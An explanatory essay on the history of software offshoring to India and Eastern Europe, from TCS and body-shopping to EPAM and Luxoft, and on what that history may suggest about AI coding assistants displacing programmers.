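# Software offshoring to India and Eastern Europe as a precedent for AI replacing programmers

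## The comparison and the terms it uses

Software offshoring is the practice of moving programming and related work to another country, usually one where programmers earn much less. According to Dossani and Kenney's *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering*, American companies began sending software work to India, Ireland and Israel in the 1970s, and the amounts became significant in the mid-1990s. Eastern European countries entered the trade after the Cold War, selling mostly to Western Europe. Companies offshored work to save money. At Broadcom, a Californian chip company that Dossani and Kenney studied, Indian operations cost on average a third of what American ones did, even though the company had moved some expatriate engineers to India at higher pay.

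For a generation, programmers in the client countries, those whose companies send work abroad, have competed with people who would do a good part of their work for a fraction of the pay. They now face another cheap substitute in AI coding assistants, which write, explain, test and correct code. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and code on request. People disagree completely about whether the experience with offshoring is a useful guide to AI.

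### Two opposite lessons

Optimists argue that the offshoring scare of the 2000s came to little and that the AI scare will too. The best-known number from the offshoring scare came from the economist Alan Blinder, who estimated in 2007 that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of moving abroad. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) judged that pessimism misplaced. Ozimek was writing only about offshoring, but others have since applied the point to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened its 2026 study of AI and employment by citing the offshoring estimate as a reason for humility about forecasts. But the fact that a forecast was too high in 2007 does not mean the next one will be.

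Working programmers have their own version of the comparison. *Copilot Is Outsourcing 2.0* (Blodgett, 2025) likens the excitement over Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, to the outsourcing craze of the 2000s, when executives without technical training hoped to replace their engineers with cheaper ones abroad. Blodgett argues that this failed because engineers do more than type code and are not interchangeable. If that is right, the argument should apply to AI as well as to offshore engineers.

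The pessimistic view is that offshoring took the routine coding jobs, and that AI will take them faster and go further. Such pessimism has a long and mixed record. The trade magazine Datamation recalls that Edward Yourdon, a well-known writer on software, predicted in 1992 that the American programmer would be extinct by the end of the decade. Instead, practically every trained American programmer had a job as the 1990s closed. But the magazine thought things had changed by the time Yourdon wrote a follow-up book, *Outsource*, and it took the title as the explanation of where the programming jobs had gone. The blog Hellas AI starts from manufacturing, where skilled people and suppliers gather around factories and scatter when the factories leave. It argues that if AI replaces junior programmers as offshoring once did, much of the craft's unwritten knowledge could be gone in about thirty years,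 and AI might by then be replacing senior programmers too. The newsletter Leadprompt (2025) is written by an engineer who started out in the early 2000s, when young engineers feared cheaper colleagues overseas, and who now thinks AI threatens both groups. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, similarly expects offshore staff to be among the first affected.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. People who draw the hopeful lesson usually have total employment in mind, while people who draw the gloomy one are thinking of particular kinds of work and of newcomers. Both could be right. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives the example of American manufacturing, where employment plunged in the 2001 recession under pressure from Chinese trade and offshoring as well as the downturn, while the rest of the job market looked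 sound. The gloomy lesson also includes the claim that AI will "go further", which is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do and needs evidence about AI, not just the history of offshoring.

### What software work consists of

Banks buy a lot of custom software because, as Dossani and Kenney explain, their requirements vary too much for one packaged product to suit them all. Suppose a bank's managers want its payments system to let customers send money from a phone and have it arrive within seconds.

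An analyst first has to find out what that involves. The analyst talks to the payments staff, the fraud team and the lawyers, and learns that any payment above $5,000 needs an extra check and that branch staff sometimes cancel payments by telephone, a habit nobody had written down. From this the analyst writes a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is exact enough for someone else to build it. One line might read, "If the amount exceeds the available balance, refuse the payment, record the refusal and tell the customer within two seconds."

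Next, a senior engineer designs the system by dividing it into parts. One keeps the balances, another checks for fraud, and a third sends instructions to the network that connects the banks. The engineer also specifies what each part will receive and return. This is modularisation, splitting production into parts with standard interfaces so that each can be made separately. So the programmer who writes the fraud check doesn't need to see the code that keeps the balances.

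Most outsiders think of coding as the whole job. In this step, a programmer turns the line about balances into instructions that look up the account, compare two numbers, subtract one from the other and write a record. In testing, someone tries to break the result by sending a payment for exactly the balance, then one for a cent more, then two at the same instant when the account can cover only one. Integration joins the new parts to each other and to the bank's existing systems, which may include a ledger program from the 1980s whose programmers have retired.

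In a large company, colleagues review each change, automated tests check it against existing systems, a scan looks for security holes and someone approves the release before finished code reaches customers (Raymond and Dillon 2026, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*). Many companies must also log every change and control the region where they store their code, which matters to a bank thinking of sending work abroad. Maintenance continues for as long as the bank uses the system, because regulators change limits and customers find faults.

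Real projects return to earlier stages, though textbooks used to draw the stages as a waterfall, each flowing into the next. The programmer writing the balance check notices that the specification doesn't cover overdrafts, and somebody has to ask the payments staff again. Many teams now go through the whole cycle every week or two. The stages are therefore kinds of work more than periods of time, and they require different skills, which earn different pay. Dossani and Kenney give American rates for the early 2000s of $80 to $120 an hour for consulting, which includes working out what the client needs and designing the system, and $25 an hour for writing applications.

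### Who does the work, and where

People often confuse offshoring with outsourcing. Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether to an outside contractor or to the company's own office there. Outsourcing means paying another company to do the work, at home or abroad.

A bank could hire a software firm across town, which would be outsourcing but not offshoring. It could open its own office in Bangalore and recruit programmers there, which would be offshoring without outsourcing. Such an office is called a captive centre, though since the 2010s the industry has preferred "global capability centre". The bank could also do both by signing a contract with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian company. TCS is a vendor, a company that sells software work to clients, as are Infosys, also Indian, and EPAM, which built its business on programmers in Eastern Europe. A vendor's staff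 may work onsite at the client's premises or offshore in their own country, and a single contract often includes both. Sending work to a nearby country in the same time zone, such as from Germany to Poland, is usually called nearshoring.

Writers in the 2000s used the term much more loosely. A panel of the US National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA 2006) concluded that the large number of terms had hindered real understanding of the subject, and recommended a broad definition. Bednarzik (2005), in *Restructuring information technology*, defined offshoring more narrowly, as replacing services supplied at home with imported ones. Holmström Olsson and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Offshoring*, point out that the word once covered work sent to any foreign country, but later writers used it only for work sent to poorer ones.

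These choices change the numbers. Netscaler, a Silicon Valley company that made equipment for managing internet traffic, hired an Indian contractor in 2001. It later set up its own Indian subsidiary and took on many of the contractor's developers, who went on doing the same sort of work in India. A measure of contracts with vendors would have fallen as a result, while a measure of offshoring would have stayed the same.

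A tradable task is one that a person can do far away and deliver over a network with little loss of quality. Blinder's forecast, as Ozimek restates it, depended on whether the work must happen at a particular place and whether its quality suffers when it is delivered from a distance. Office cleaning must be done on site, so it isn't tradable. Data entry is tradable by both criteria, and so was programming in Blinder's ranking.

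Few tasks stay permanently on one side of that line. The economist Richard Baldwin, interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, says digital technology opened office work to distant competition by making it far easier to move and process information over long distances. Modularisation also contributed. Dossani and Kenney write that in the 1980s many manufacturers settled on one operating system, Unix, and one programming language, C, so a programmer could work from a specification without knowing whose machine the code would run on or what sort of application it would support. In the bank's project, the balance check is highly tradable once someone has written that line about refusing payments, but the conversation in which the analyst found out about the telephone cancellations is much less tradable.

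### Tasks, jobs and hires that never happen

Offshoring and AI both act on the tasks that make up a job. In Fortune (2026), Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, notes that programmers spend as much as 70 per cent of their time on things other than programming, mostly dealing with other employees. He compares them with school principals, who spend a fifth of their time on reports. If AI took over the reports, a school would still need a principal.

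That is less true of a large department than of one principal. Suppose a bank has a hundred programmers who each spend 30 per cent of their time on code. If all the coding goes elsewhere, seventy people could in principle do the rest, provided the bank can redistribute the work among them. The bank might also keep all hundred and build things it could not previously afford. Economists call this second possibility the productivity effect, in which making some tasks cheaper raises output and therefore demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. Raymond and Dillon separate the forces within a firm in a similar way. A company that produces more software needs more people, one that produces the same software more efficiently needs fewer, and one that redistributes tasks between roles needs different people. Knowing that programming is tradable, or that an AI model can write code, is not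 enough to tell which force will be strongest.

Jobs can also disappear without dismissals. For example, a bank with 1,000 programmers might lose 8 per cent of them each year for ordinary reasons and normally hire 80 replacements. If it hired only 50 people a year instead, it would have about 790 programmers after ten years without having laid anyone off. The people who lose out are those the bank would otherwise have hired, and most of them will never know it. Bednarzik already distinguished the displacement of existing workers from "decreased domestic hiring", and cited a forecast by the consultancy Global Insight of jobs that the industry would "lose (or never create)". Which of the two happens depends partly on the country and the technology. Raymond and Dillon cite research showing that industrial automation displaced existing workers in the Netherlands, while robots in Germany shifted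 the burden onto young people entering work.

Hires that never happen are also hard to see in statistics. American unemployment surveys classify jobless people by their previous occupation, and Anthropic points out that many new graduates have none. A computer science graduate who cannot find a first programming job is not counted as an unemployed programmer, and may drop out of the figures altogether by going back to university.

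### What a good precedent needs

To support a prediction about AI, offshoring should have affected programmers through a similar mechanism, at a similar scale and speed, and someone should have measured its effects.

Which parts of the history of offshoring apply to AI depends on why offshoring stopped where it did. In *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* (2026), the programmer Oren Eini, who blogs as Ayende, argues that sending requirements to an AI model is much like sending them to a development shop overseas. Both require a clear specification and careful checking of what comes back, and both move the hard part from writing code to design and verification. If Eini is right, and many jobs stayed at home because it was difficult to say exactly what one wanted, AI should run into the same obstacle. But if the obstacle was mostly a ten-hour time difference and a bad telephone line, AI does not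 face it, and the fact that offshoring stopped at some point is no reason to expect AI to stop there.

Scale and speed matter because labour markets take time to adjust. If 8 per cent of a bank's programmers leave each year, the bank can cope with a 5 per cent annual fall in its need for programmers by hiring fewer replacements. A 20 per cent fall would mean dismissals, and if every bank dismissed programmers at the same time, those programmers would have few places to go. A fast change can therefore have very different effects from a slow one, even if both eventually remove the same number of tasks.

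The last requirement, measured outcomes, is hard to meet because it depends on estimating how many programmers the client countries would have employed without offshoring. Bednarzik warned that the effect had to be separated from the 2001 recession, rising productivity and the normal opening and closing of companies. The basic records were also poor. American government figures for software imports from India differed so much from those of Nasscom, the Indian industry's association, that Dossani and Kenney printed the two side by side to illustrate the problem. A task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, found that almost all estimates of the work sent abroad came from consulting firms, as Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi report in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*. The American government's survey of mass layoffs did ask employers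 directly about work moved overseas, but only from 2004 and only about layoffs of fifty or more people, so it left out programmers whom companies never hired.

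## How India came to export software, 1974 to 2006

Indian companies began exporting software partly because they wanted computers, which they could not import without the government's permission. According to *State policy, liberalisation and the development of the Indian software industry* (Heeks, 1991), Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) was the first to win that permission by promising to export software in return. The Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate, had set up TCS in 1968 to process the group's data, and TCS was also the Indian sales agent for Burroughs, an American maker of mainframe computers. In 1974 Burroughs asked TCS for programmers to install its system software at the offices of American customers. That contract was India's first software export. Other firms then made similar bargains with the government, but many were more interested in leasing time on the imported computer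 to Indian customers, and some stopped exporting once they had met their quota.

The programmers travelled because it was hard to do the work in India. Under the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973, a foreign company could own at most 40 per cent of a business operating in India. IBM left in 1978 rather than accept this, and other foreign companies also closed their Indian operations. According to Dossani's *Origins and Growth of the Software Industry in India* (2005), the law closed off product development by foreign firms. Indian firms paid import duty of 135 per cent on hardware and 100 per cent on software, and banks would not lend to software exporters because the government didn't classify software as an industry. Indian firms could not open sales offices abroad until 1979.

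An Indian firm that sent programmers abroad needed little more than a foreign contact, some money and a list of programmers to hire, because the client supplied the computer, the office and the instructions. Critics called the practice "body-shopping". In 1980 the industry exported $4 million worth of software, shared among 21 firms. Body-shopping earned foreign currency quickly, but the firms learned slowly from it because assignments usually lasted less than a year, the client's managers made the decisions, and many programmers stayed abroad when their contracts ended. Even in the late 1980s, Heeks estimated, exporters were losing 15 to 20 per cent of their staff every year, about three-quarters of them to jobs or courses overseas.

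### Separating the program from the machine

In the 1970s a programmer usually had to work near the computer that would run the program. Each manufacturer supplied its own operating system, the software that manages a computer's files, memory and devices, so a payroll program written for a Burroughs mainframe would not run on an IBM one. A programmer in Bombay writing for an American bank therefore needed the same kind of mainframe as the bank, and Indian import duties more than doubled its price.

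During the 1980s, Unix, C and the workstation reduced the need for a vendor to work on the same make of computer as its client. Unix was an operating system that many manufacturers could adopt, so programs could open files and obtain memory in the same way on different machines. C was a programming language that let a programmer write a program once, and a compiler for each type of computer then translated it into that machine's instructions. The workstation was a computer small enough for a vendor to buy and powerful enough for programmers to write and test on. A vendor could now write a program on one make of workstation and send the text to a client that owned another, where it could be compiled, often with only small changes.

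The modularisation that Dossani and Kenney describe suited Indian firms, which had plenty of programmers but little knowledge of American banks or insurers. TCS pioneered an arrangement in which its staff wrote all the code in India while foreign partners dealt with the client and did the design. The spread of Unix also created work, because companies had to convert their older programs to run on it.

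But the work moved to India slowly. In 1988 only 10 per cent of the Indian industry's workforce was in India. The share reached 41 per cent in 2000 and 71 per cent in 2004. Heeks measured work instead of staff and put the share done in India in 1988/89 at about 25 per cent. If Unix and C had been enough to move the work, far more of it should have been done in India by then.

Heeks's interviews with Indian managers help to explain the delay in moving work to India. Clients didn't yet trust firms they had never used, so they kept the work on site, where they could watch it. Many Indian firms still lacked the client's type of computer, which suggests that Unix had not made all machines alike. Software also required constant conversation between clients and developers, and telephone calls to India were expensive and unreliable. Sending people abroad brought in money with little investment. Staff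 also wanted to go, and if one company refused to send them, they joined another that would.

### The 1984 policy and the first data links

Rajiv Gandhi became prime minister in 1984, and his government's New Computer Policy removed several obstacles that earlier governments had created. It cut import duties on hardware and software to 60 per cent, made software exporters eligible for bank loans and freed them from the licensing system. Foreign companies could again own an Indian subsidiary outright, provided it produced only for export. In 1985 the government exempted export revenue from income tax. *The Country Perspective*, a chapter by Balatchandirane, Blasgen and colleagues for the Association for Computing Machinery's task force, argues that the tax exemption and the foreign currency together made the domestic market look unattractive by comparison.

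Scholars disagree about how much credit the policy deserves. Dossani gives most of it to private firms and says the state's own ventures in computing failed. Heeks thought state intervention had been necessary, but found no clear link between liberalisation and exports in the aggregate figures. Exports grew by 9 per cent in 1985, the year after the reform, and by 40 per cent in 1986. The government also reversed part of the reform. The duty on software had risen again to 110 per cent by 1991, and it fell to 10 per cent only in 1995. The number of software firms rose from 35 in 1984 to 700 in 1990, but most of the new ones were tiny. Heeks reports that about 80 per cent of firms in 1988/89 had a turnover below $50,000, and that most of those consisted of one or two people.

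Texas Instruments, the American chip maker, was the first well-known foreign company to use the new rules. It opened an office in Bangalore in 1984 or 1985 (accounts differ) and asked the government for permission to lease a data line to the United States. The line would carry 64 kilobits a second, or about a megabyte every two minutes. Officials worried about letting a foreign company have such a line, and approval took three years. From 1987, satellite links connected the Bangalore office with the company's headquarters in Houston.

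A link like this dealt with several of the problems that had kept programmers abroad. A programmer at a terminal in India could work directly on the client's mainframe, so nobody had to import another one. The client could look at unfinished software each day and ask for changes. By mid-1990, according to Heeks, at least eight Indian exporters were working this way.

Most firms could not afford a private link, so the government set up the Software Technology Parks of India in 1990. The park in Bangalore installed a satellite dish and shared the connection among its tenants. Firms in the parks also got simpler paperwork and could import equipment free of duty against their export earnings. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the parks gave domestic firms preferential access to the infrastructure that offshore work required. Desai (2003), in *The Dynamics of the Indian Information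 Technology Industry*, dates the rise of an export industry inside India to the early 1990s, after small satellite dishes connected firms with their main markets. This account fits the figures on staff location better than an explanation based on Unix alone. Later in the decade, the internet cut the cost of sending data much further.

Cheap links would have been of little use without engineers. Arora and Gambardella (2005), in *The Globalization of the Software Industry*, point out that India was producing more engineers than its slow-growing industry could employ. In richer Asian economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, young engineers had good jobs in manufacturing, so fewer were available for software. India then expanded the supply quickly, from about 60,000 approved places for engineering students in 1987–88 to about 340,000 in 2003. Privately financed colleges accounted for nearly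 80 per cent of the later figure, although many people doubted the quality of the teaching. Bangalore gained most because land cost less there than in Bombay, its small firms had little trouble with unions, and the four southern states around it trained about half the country's engineers.

### A small team abroad and a large one at home

By the 1990s these changes had produced the standard way of selling Indian software. A few people worked at the client's premises, where they collected requirements, wrote specifications and answered questions, while a larger team in India wrote and tested the code. In the bank project described earlier, the onsite analyst would learn that branch staff cancel payments by telephone, add the rule to the specification and send it to Bangalore in the evening. Programmers there could work on it while the bank's staff slept. But if the rule was unclear and nobody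 noticed until mid-morning in Bangalore, the answer had to wait until New York woke up, which could delay the work by a day.

At first a foreign firm often did the work at the client's site. Heeks quotes a 1988 brochure from the American computer maker Wang, in which an American consultancy established the client's needs and designed the software, an Indian company programmed and tested it, and the consultancy returned to install it. Indian vendors gradually took over the earlier stages too, a progression Heeks called a "trust curve". Clients first handed over coding, then design, and eventually some gave the vendor only a statement of the problem.

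Heeks also collected vendors' prices for 1988/89, which show why the mixed team was attractive. The table below prices a team of one project manager, two analysts and seven programmers with two to four years' experience. It uses the midpoints of Heeks's monthly ranges, except that his figure for an American agency's project manager is a minimum. The team size and the 160-hour month are assumptions made for the example.

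| Monthly charge | American agency | Indian vendor, everyone onsite | Indian vendor, programmers in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 project manager | $8,500 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| 2 analysts | $15,500 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| 7 programmers | $45,500 | $26,250 | $15,750 |
| Whole team | $69,500 | $40,750 | $30,250 |
| Average per hour | $43 | $25 | $19 |

The last figure is the blended rate, an average of the onsite and offshore rates weighted by the hours worked in each place. The three people onsite cost about $30 an hour on average and the seven in India about $14, so the blended rate is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 14, or roughly $19. That is 56 per cent less than the client would pay the American agency. Most of the saving comes from hiring an Indian vendor, even if everyone worked onsite, and the rest comes from doing most of the work in India. Rates rose later. Information Age's *IT services’ new mix*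 gives about $25 an hour for developers at companies such as Wipro, another large Indian vendor.

The saving was only a half, although Indian salaries at the time were about a sixth or a seventh of American ones. Heeks's breakdown shows where the rest of the difference went. For a programmer with two or three years' experience, an Indian vendor charged $3,500 a month onsite, of which $1,900 covered living allowances, rent, travel and visas. Keeping the same person in India removed that $1,900 and added $400 for computer time and extra administration, which reduced the charge to $2,000. The vendor made $550 in both cases, about 16 per cent of the price onsite and 27 per cent offshore, so it had its own reason to move the work to India once clients allowed it.

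The cost comparison depends on how productive the programmers in India were. Heeks found that Indian developers working abroad produced at least as much code per day as Western ones, but that development inside India was typically 10 to 50 per cent less productive, mainly for lack of equipment and project management. If the seven programmers in the example are a quarter less productive in India, the vendor needs about nine of them, and the team costs some $35,500 a month, which is still less than having everyone onsite. At 40 per cent less productive, the saving disappears, and at 50 per cent the offshore team costs more. The productivity gap was widest at smaller firms, so sending people abroad may have been the sensible choice for some of them.

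### Certificates for work that clients could not inspect

Clients had no good way to judge a distant vendor's work in advance, because custom software doesn't exist when the client signs the contract. They relied on reputation and past projects, and Heeks points out that this favoured large, long-established firms. A few newer firms had to spend two or three years on marketing before they won their first export order.

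Vendors could also show a rating under the Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, developed the model to help the department judge its software contractors. Assessors examined how an organisation ran its projects and rated it from level one to level five. At level one, success depended on individual effort. At level two, the organisation could plan and track a project well enough to repeat an earlier success, and at level three it used the same written process throughout. Level four required it to measure quality and productivity, and level five required it to use those measurements to keep improving.

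Indian vendors pursued the top level and advertised it. Buyers could see from the rating that a vendor reviewed its code, recorded its defects and controlled changes to the specification. The rating also gave vendors a reason to adopt habits that distributed work required anyway. Programmers in a small firm where, as some managers told Heeks, "we just plan as we go along", could ask each other questions across the room, but a team split between New Jersey and Bangalore had to write things down. Narayana Murthy of Infosys argued in Business Standard's *Behind the Indian outsourcing craze* that offshoring depended on both cheap labour and well-developed processes for running projects in several places.

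The assessment covered the process, not the product, so a vendor at level five could still build the wrong thing by following a mistaken specification exactly. Some evidence suggests that clients were satisfied. In Forrester's *Offshore Vendors Provide Better Value For The Money*, respondents rated their offshore provider better than American firms on quality 71 per cent of the time and on timeliness 67 per cent, and Forrester credited the vendors' strict development processes. However, the respondents were companies that had already chosen to work offshore, and the survey may have missed those that had tried it and given up. The ratings also can't separate the effect of the certificates from that of experience.

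### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, a bank's computer could subtract 85 from 99 and correctly find that a loan from 1985 was 14 years old. In 2000, it would subtract 85 from 00 and get minus 85. Before then, companies had to find every date in programs that sometimes ran to millions of lines, change how the program stored or read it, and test the result.

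Y2K repair work was dull, easy to specify and enormous, and there weren't enough American programmers to do it. Balatchandirane and colleagues say it became a serious issue in 1998, but was not especially attractive business because most of it was unsophisticated and done at the client's site. It did introduce many foreign companies to Indian vendors for the first time. It also led many clients to replace their old systems with standard packages from suppliers such as Oracle and SAP. Indian programmers could train on these packages and earn certificates that employers everywhere recognised. Arora and Gambardella add that converting European systems to the euro provided similar work, and that Indian firms learned from the boom of those years how to run large projects.

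Year 2000 repairs account for only part of the growth of the 1990s. India's software exports kept rising after the repairs were finished and the American technology boom had collapsed, from $5.3 billion in the financial year 2001 to $7.1 billion in 2003. The number of people working for exporters rose from 162,000 in 2000 to 260,000 in 2003.

### How large the trade became

Writers usually cite figures from Dossani and Kenney, who put India's software exports at about $105 million in 1990, $6.2 billion in 2000 and $17.1 billion in 2005. That is growth of about 50 per cent a year in the 1990s and 22 per cent a year over the next five years. They put employment in the exporting firms at 27,500 in 1995 and 513,000 in 2005, which is growth of about 34 per cent a year.

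Heeks put India's software exports at $98.1 million for 1989, which is consistent with the slightly higher 1990 figure. This is hardly an independent check, though, because Dossani and Kenney took the 1990 figure from his later work. Heeks warned that all such statistics were estimates based on questionnaires. Some companies never returned them, and some of those that did reported orders instead of earnings. He estimated that India's net earnings in 1989 were only $31.9 million, about a third of the total, after deducting travel, allowances, marketing, imported equipment and the profits of foreign owners.

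Sources differ on the later figures. Another of Dossani and Kenney's tables, based on Nasscom data, gives exports of $5.3 billion in the financial year 2001 and $6.2 billion in 2002. The usual figure for 2000 may therefore be dated a year or more too early, or may include additional services. The $17.1 billion was an estimate for the financial year 2006. Arora and Gambardella report total sales of $12.5 billion in 2002, with 80 per cent exported. That implies exports of about $10 billion, well above Nasscom's $7.1 billion for software in the financial year 2003, probably because they use a wider definition. Their average growth rate of 40 per cent for the 1990s also includes the domestic market, which grew more slowly.

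Arora and Gambardella's figure of 250,000 workers in March 2003 is close to Dossani and Kenney's 260,000 for that year. Balatchandirane and colleagues give 697,000 for March 2005, but about half of those people served Indian customers. The remaining 350,000 or so worked on exports, almost the same as Dossani's 345,000 for 2004. Reported export employment then jumps to 513,000 in a single year, much faster than export revenue grew, probably in part because of a change in who was counted. Whichever figures are used, export employment grew from a few thousand in 1990 to several hundred thousand fifteen years later.

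### Why American and Indian figures disagreed

The largest discrepancy was between Indian and US figures for the same trade. For 2003, the United States recorded $420 million in imports from India of business, professional and technical services, a category that includes computer work. India recorded about $8.7 billion in similar exports to the United States, roughly 20 times as much. GAO's *U.S. and India Data on Offshoring Show Significant Differences* (2005) identified five causes of the gap.

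The clearest reason for the gap was how each country counted programmers who travelled. If an Indian vendor sent a programmer to New Jersey for eighteen months, India counted the work as an export. The United States, following international standards, treated anyone staying a year or more as a resident and counted no import. Indian officials thought this might explain 40 to 50 per cent of the gap. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, found that temporary workers abroad had delivered about 47 per cent of computer-service exports in 2002. That share is plausible for the model described above, since the three people onsite in the worked example are less than a third of the team but account for 48 per cent of the bill. The programmer in New Jersey could also appear in American employment statistics as working in the United States, which affects any count of the jobs that moved.

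A second cause was trade within companies. India counted software that American firms bought from their own Indian subsidiaries. The American figures for individual countries left these purchases out, because officials doubted that companies could divide such payments accurately by country and type of service. Across all countries, trade within companies made up about 73 per cent of American imports in this category. If the share for India was the same, including this trade would raise the American figure from $420 million to about $1.6 billion.

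India also counted software shipped inside computers, which the United States classed as goods, and sales to American companies' offices in third countries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American trade figures, also had trouble identifying importers. GAO gave it the names of 104 firms that public sources suggested were buying services from India. The bureau had 87 of them on its mailing lists, and only 15 had reported any imports from India.

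Other rich countries had the same trouble. A 2004 report by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, found that 97 per cent of the computer services India claimed to export to its large members were missing from those members' import figures. According to BEA, the American bureau, the gap with India either disappears or shrinks substantially once the definitions match, depending on the adjustments. The Reserve Bank's survey, which followed international standards, also pointed to a smaller gap. GAO used its results to estimate that India exported about $3.5 billion of computer services to the United States in 2002. Nasscom's figure for that year, which covered a somewhat wider range of services, was $6.5 billion.

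## How Eastern Europe came to export software, 1991 to 2022

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Indian firms had been sending programmers to American clients for seventeen years, but Soviet programmers had not been able to do the same. According to Consulting Magazine's profile *Arkadiy Dobkin*, the Belarusian engineer who later founded EPAM envied the Indians of the late 1980s, who moved freely between their American clients and their start-ups at home. Soviet officials still thought that anyone who left should stay away.

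### What the Soviet Union left behind

The Soviet Union had plenty of programmers but hardly any software business. Balatchandirane and colleagues put the number of programmers at about 500,000 in the late 1980s, yet software made up only 1.5 to 2 per cent of spending on computer systems, compared with 50 per cent in the United States. State bodies ordered programs from other state bodies, so nobody had to find a customer or agree a price, and few people outside the military took software seriously.

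Then the state stopped paying. Makarov, who heads a Russian software trade association, and Terekhov, who heads a St Petersburg software company, describe hyperinflation, factory closures and engineers who got by as "suitcase traders", carrying goods in their luggage to sell. Some programmers emigrated, and others stayed and looked for foreign customers. Early customers included Italtel, an Italian maker of telephone equipment that needed software for its switches, and Seer Technologies of North Carolina, which needed people to rewrite old American programs.

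These programmers had little idea how to sell their work. The Wilson Center's *The Growth of Russia's IT Outsourcing Industry* reports a 2006 lecture by the consultant Daniel Satinsky, who said that most founders were academics trying to make ends meet. Their firms stayed small through the 1990s and tried to avoid the attention of the tax police. The larger ones became interested in marketing only around 2000. In 1999 a delegation from St Petersburg visited Sun, Oracle and HP in California and found that the Americans needed teams of more than 500 people, but no Russian company could supply more than 50.

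### EPAM and Luxoft

Dobkin emigrated to the United States in late 1991, at 31, and his first job there was washing dishes. In 1993 he and Leo Lozner founded EPAM, short for Effective Programming for America. According to fDi Intelligence, they ran it from their bedrooms, one in New Jersey and the other in Minsk. Consulting Magazine reports that Dobkin had a 25-person consultancy in Minsk before he left, so EPAM may not have started that small.

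EPAM divided its work much as Indian vendors did, but it was a newcomer in a market where clients already knew the Indian firms. In the Daily Herald's *Ex-Soviet programmers take on India in $48 billion market*, Dobkin explains that EPAM had no money or connections, so it tried to stand out by taking on complicated projects. In 1995 it built a customer relations system for Colgate-Palmolive. Hasso Plattner, a founder of the German software company SAP, noticed the program, and SAP became a client too. While Indian vendors earned money from Year 2000 repairs, EPAM preferred to build early online shops.

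EPAM had about 1,600 employees in 2006 and 8,125 at the end of 2011. Its revenue more than doubled from $150 million in 2009 to $335 million in 2011, according to EPAM Systems' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the American financial regulator. EPAM sold shares in New York in February 2012. By then its headquarters were in Pennsylvania, but 95 per cent of its staff worked in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. About 3,000 of its programmers and other specialists were in Belarus, 1,700 in Ukraine, 1,000 in Russia and 650 in Hungary.

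Like TCS, Luxoft started inside a larger group, the Russian technology company IBS, in Moscow in 2000. In March 2005 it was Russia's largest independent software firm, with just over 1,000 employees, and the only one with the top rating on the Capability Maturity Model that Indian vendors advertised. Its revenue reached $314.6 million in the year to March 2013, when it had more than 5,900 staff, according to The Next Web (2013). That June it too sold shares in New York, at a valuation of about $555 million. Its customers included Deutsche Bank, UBS and Boeing, according to The Moscow Times' *Luxoft Share Sale Raises $70M* (2013).

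### Western engineering centres, a tax haven in Minsk and the spread westward

Many Western companies hired Russian engineers directly. Boeing, Motorola, Sun and Nortel opened research and development centres in Russia. Intel bought two Russian technology companies in 2004, which raised its staff there from 900 to 1,550. Most of these captive centres served the parent company's worldwide operations, not the Russian market. Satinsky said that Boeing's Moscow centre did so well that the company wanted to move more development work to it, which drew protests from Seattle.

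The government of Belarus helped its software industry, though late. A 2005 decree by President Alexander Lukashenko set up the Hi-Tech Park in Minsk, where software companies paid no corporate tax, customs duty or property tax until 2020, and their employees paid a flat income tax of 9 per cent. EPAM, already twelve years old, was the first company to join. The park's director, Valery Tsepkalo, says Belarus exported about $14 million of software a year at the time, and that he had promised the president $300 million to $350 million within ten years. In 2013 companies in the park had output worth $527 million and exported 88 per cent of it. By EY's count, the park had 18,000 engineers that year and more than 30,000 about four years later.

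Poland, Hungary and Romania had lower barriers to trade with Western Europe, especially after they joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007, and many of their programmers spoke German or another Western European language. Balatchandirane and colleagues found that language largely decided where work went. British companies mostly chose India, German and Nordic ones also used Eastern Europe, and French, Italian and Spanish ones turned to Romania, Morocco and Latin America. The Russian-led vendors expanded west to follow this trade. After fourteen years in business, Luxoft had offices in Kraków, Wrocław, Bucharest and Sofia as well as in three Ukrainian cities.

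### Smaller than India's trade, and closer to some clients

The region's exports were always much smaller than India's. Five Central European countries together exported about $0.5 billion of software in 2001, against India's $6.2 billion. Satinsky estimated that Russia earned $1 billion from outsourcing in 2005 and India $22 billion, although the Indian figure included call centres and other office work. Infosys had about 150,000 employees in March 2012, eighteen times as many as EPAM had three months earlier.

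Eastern Europe was also more expensive than India. The Daily Herald gives average annual pay for software engineers in 2013, as estimated by Otkritie Capital, a Moscow investment firm. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Country | Average pay, 2013 | Share of American pay | Saving per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $95,000 | 100% | none |
| Russia, outside the biggest cities | $20,000 | 21% | $75,000 |
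| Belarus | $17,000 | 18% | $78,000 |
| India | $10,000 | 11% | $85,000 |

Belarusian engineers earned 70 per cent more than Indian ones, but an American company could still save $78,000 a year on each engineer by choosing Belarus, compared with $85,000 in India. For a team of twenty, the difference was $140,000 a year, and a few extra managers, flights and misunderstandings in India could easily cost as much. The true difference also depended on vendors' margins.

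In 2002, Deutsche Bank wanted an outside firm to maintain and improve a system that 5,000 of its investment bankers used to keep track of clients. According to Gibson's *Outsourcing* (2006), the choice came down to India and Russia. Daniel Marovitz, the bank's technology chief for global banking, expected frequent trips between London and the programmers. Moscow was three and a half hours away by air and three hours ahead, so a two-day visit was easy. Marovitz judged that travel, time differences and management would make India more expensive, and said that even a small team there could cost a lot. The bank chose the Russian firm Luxoft, which began with about 24 programmers on the project and had about 200 by 2006.

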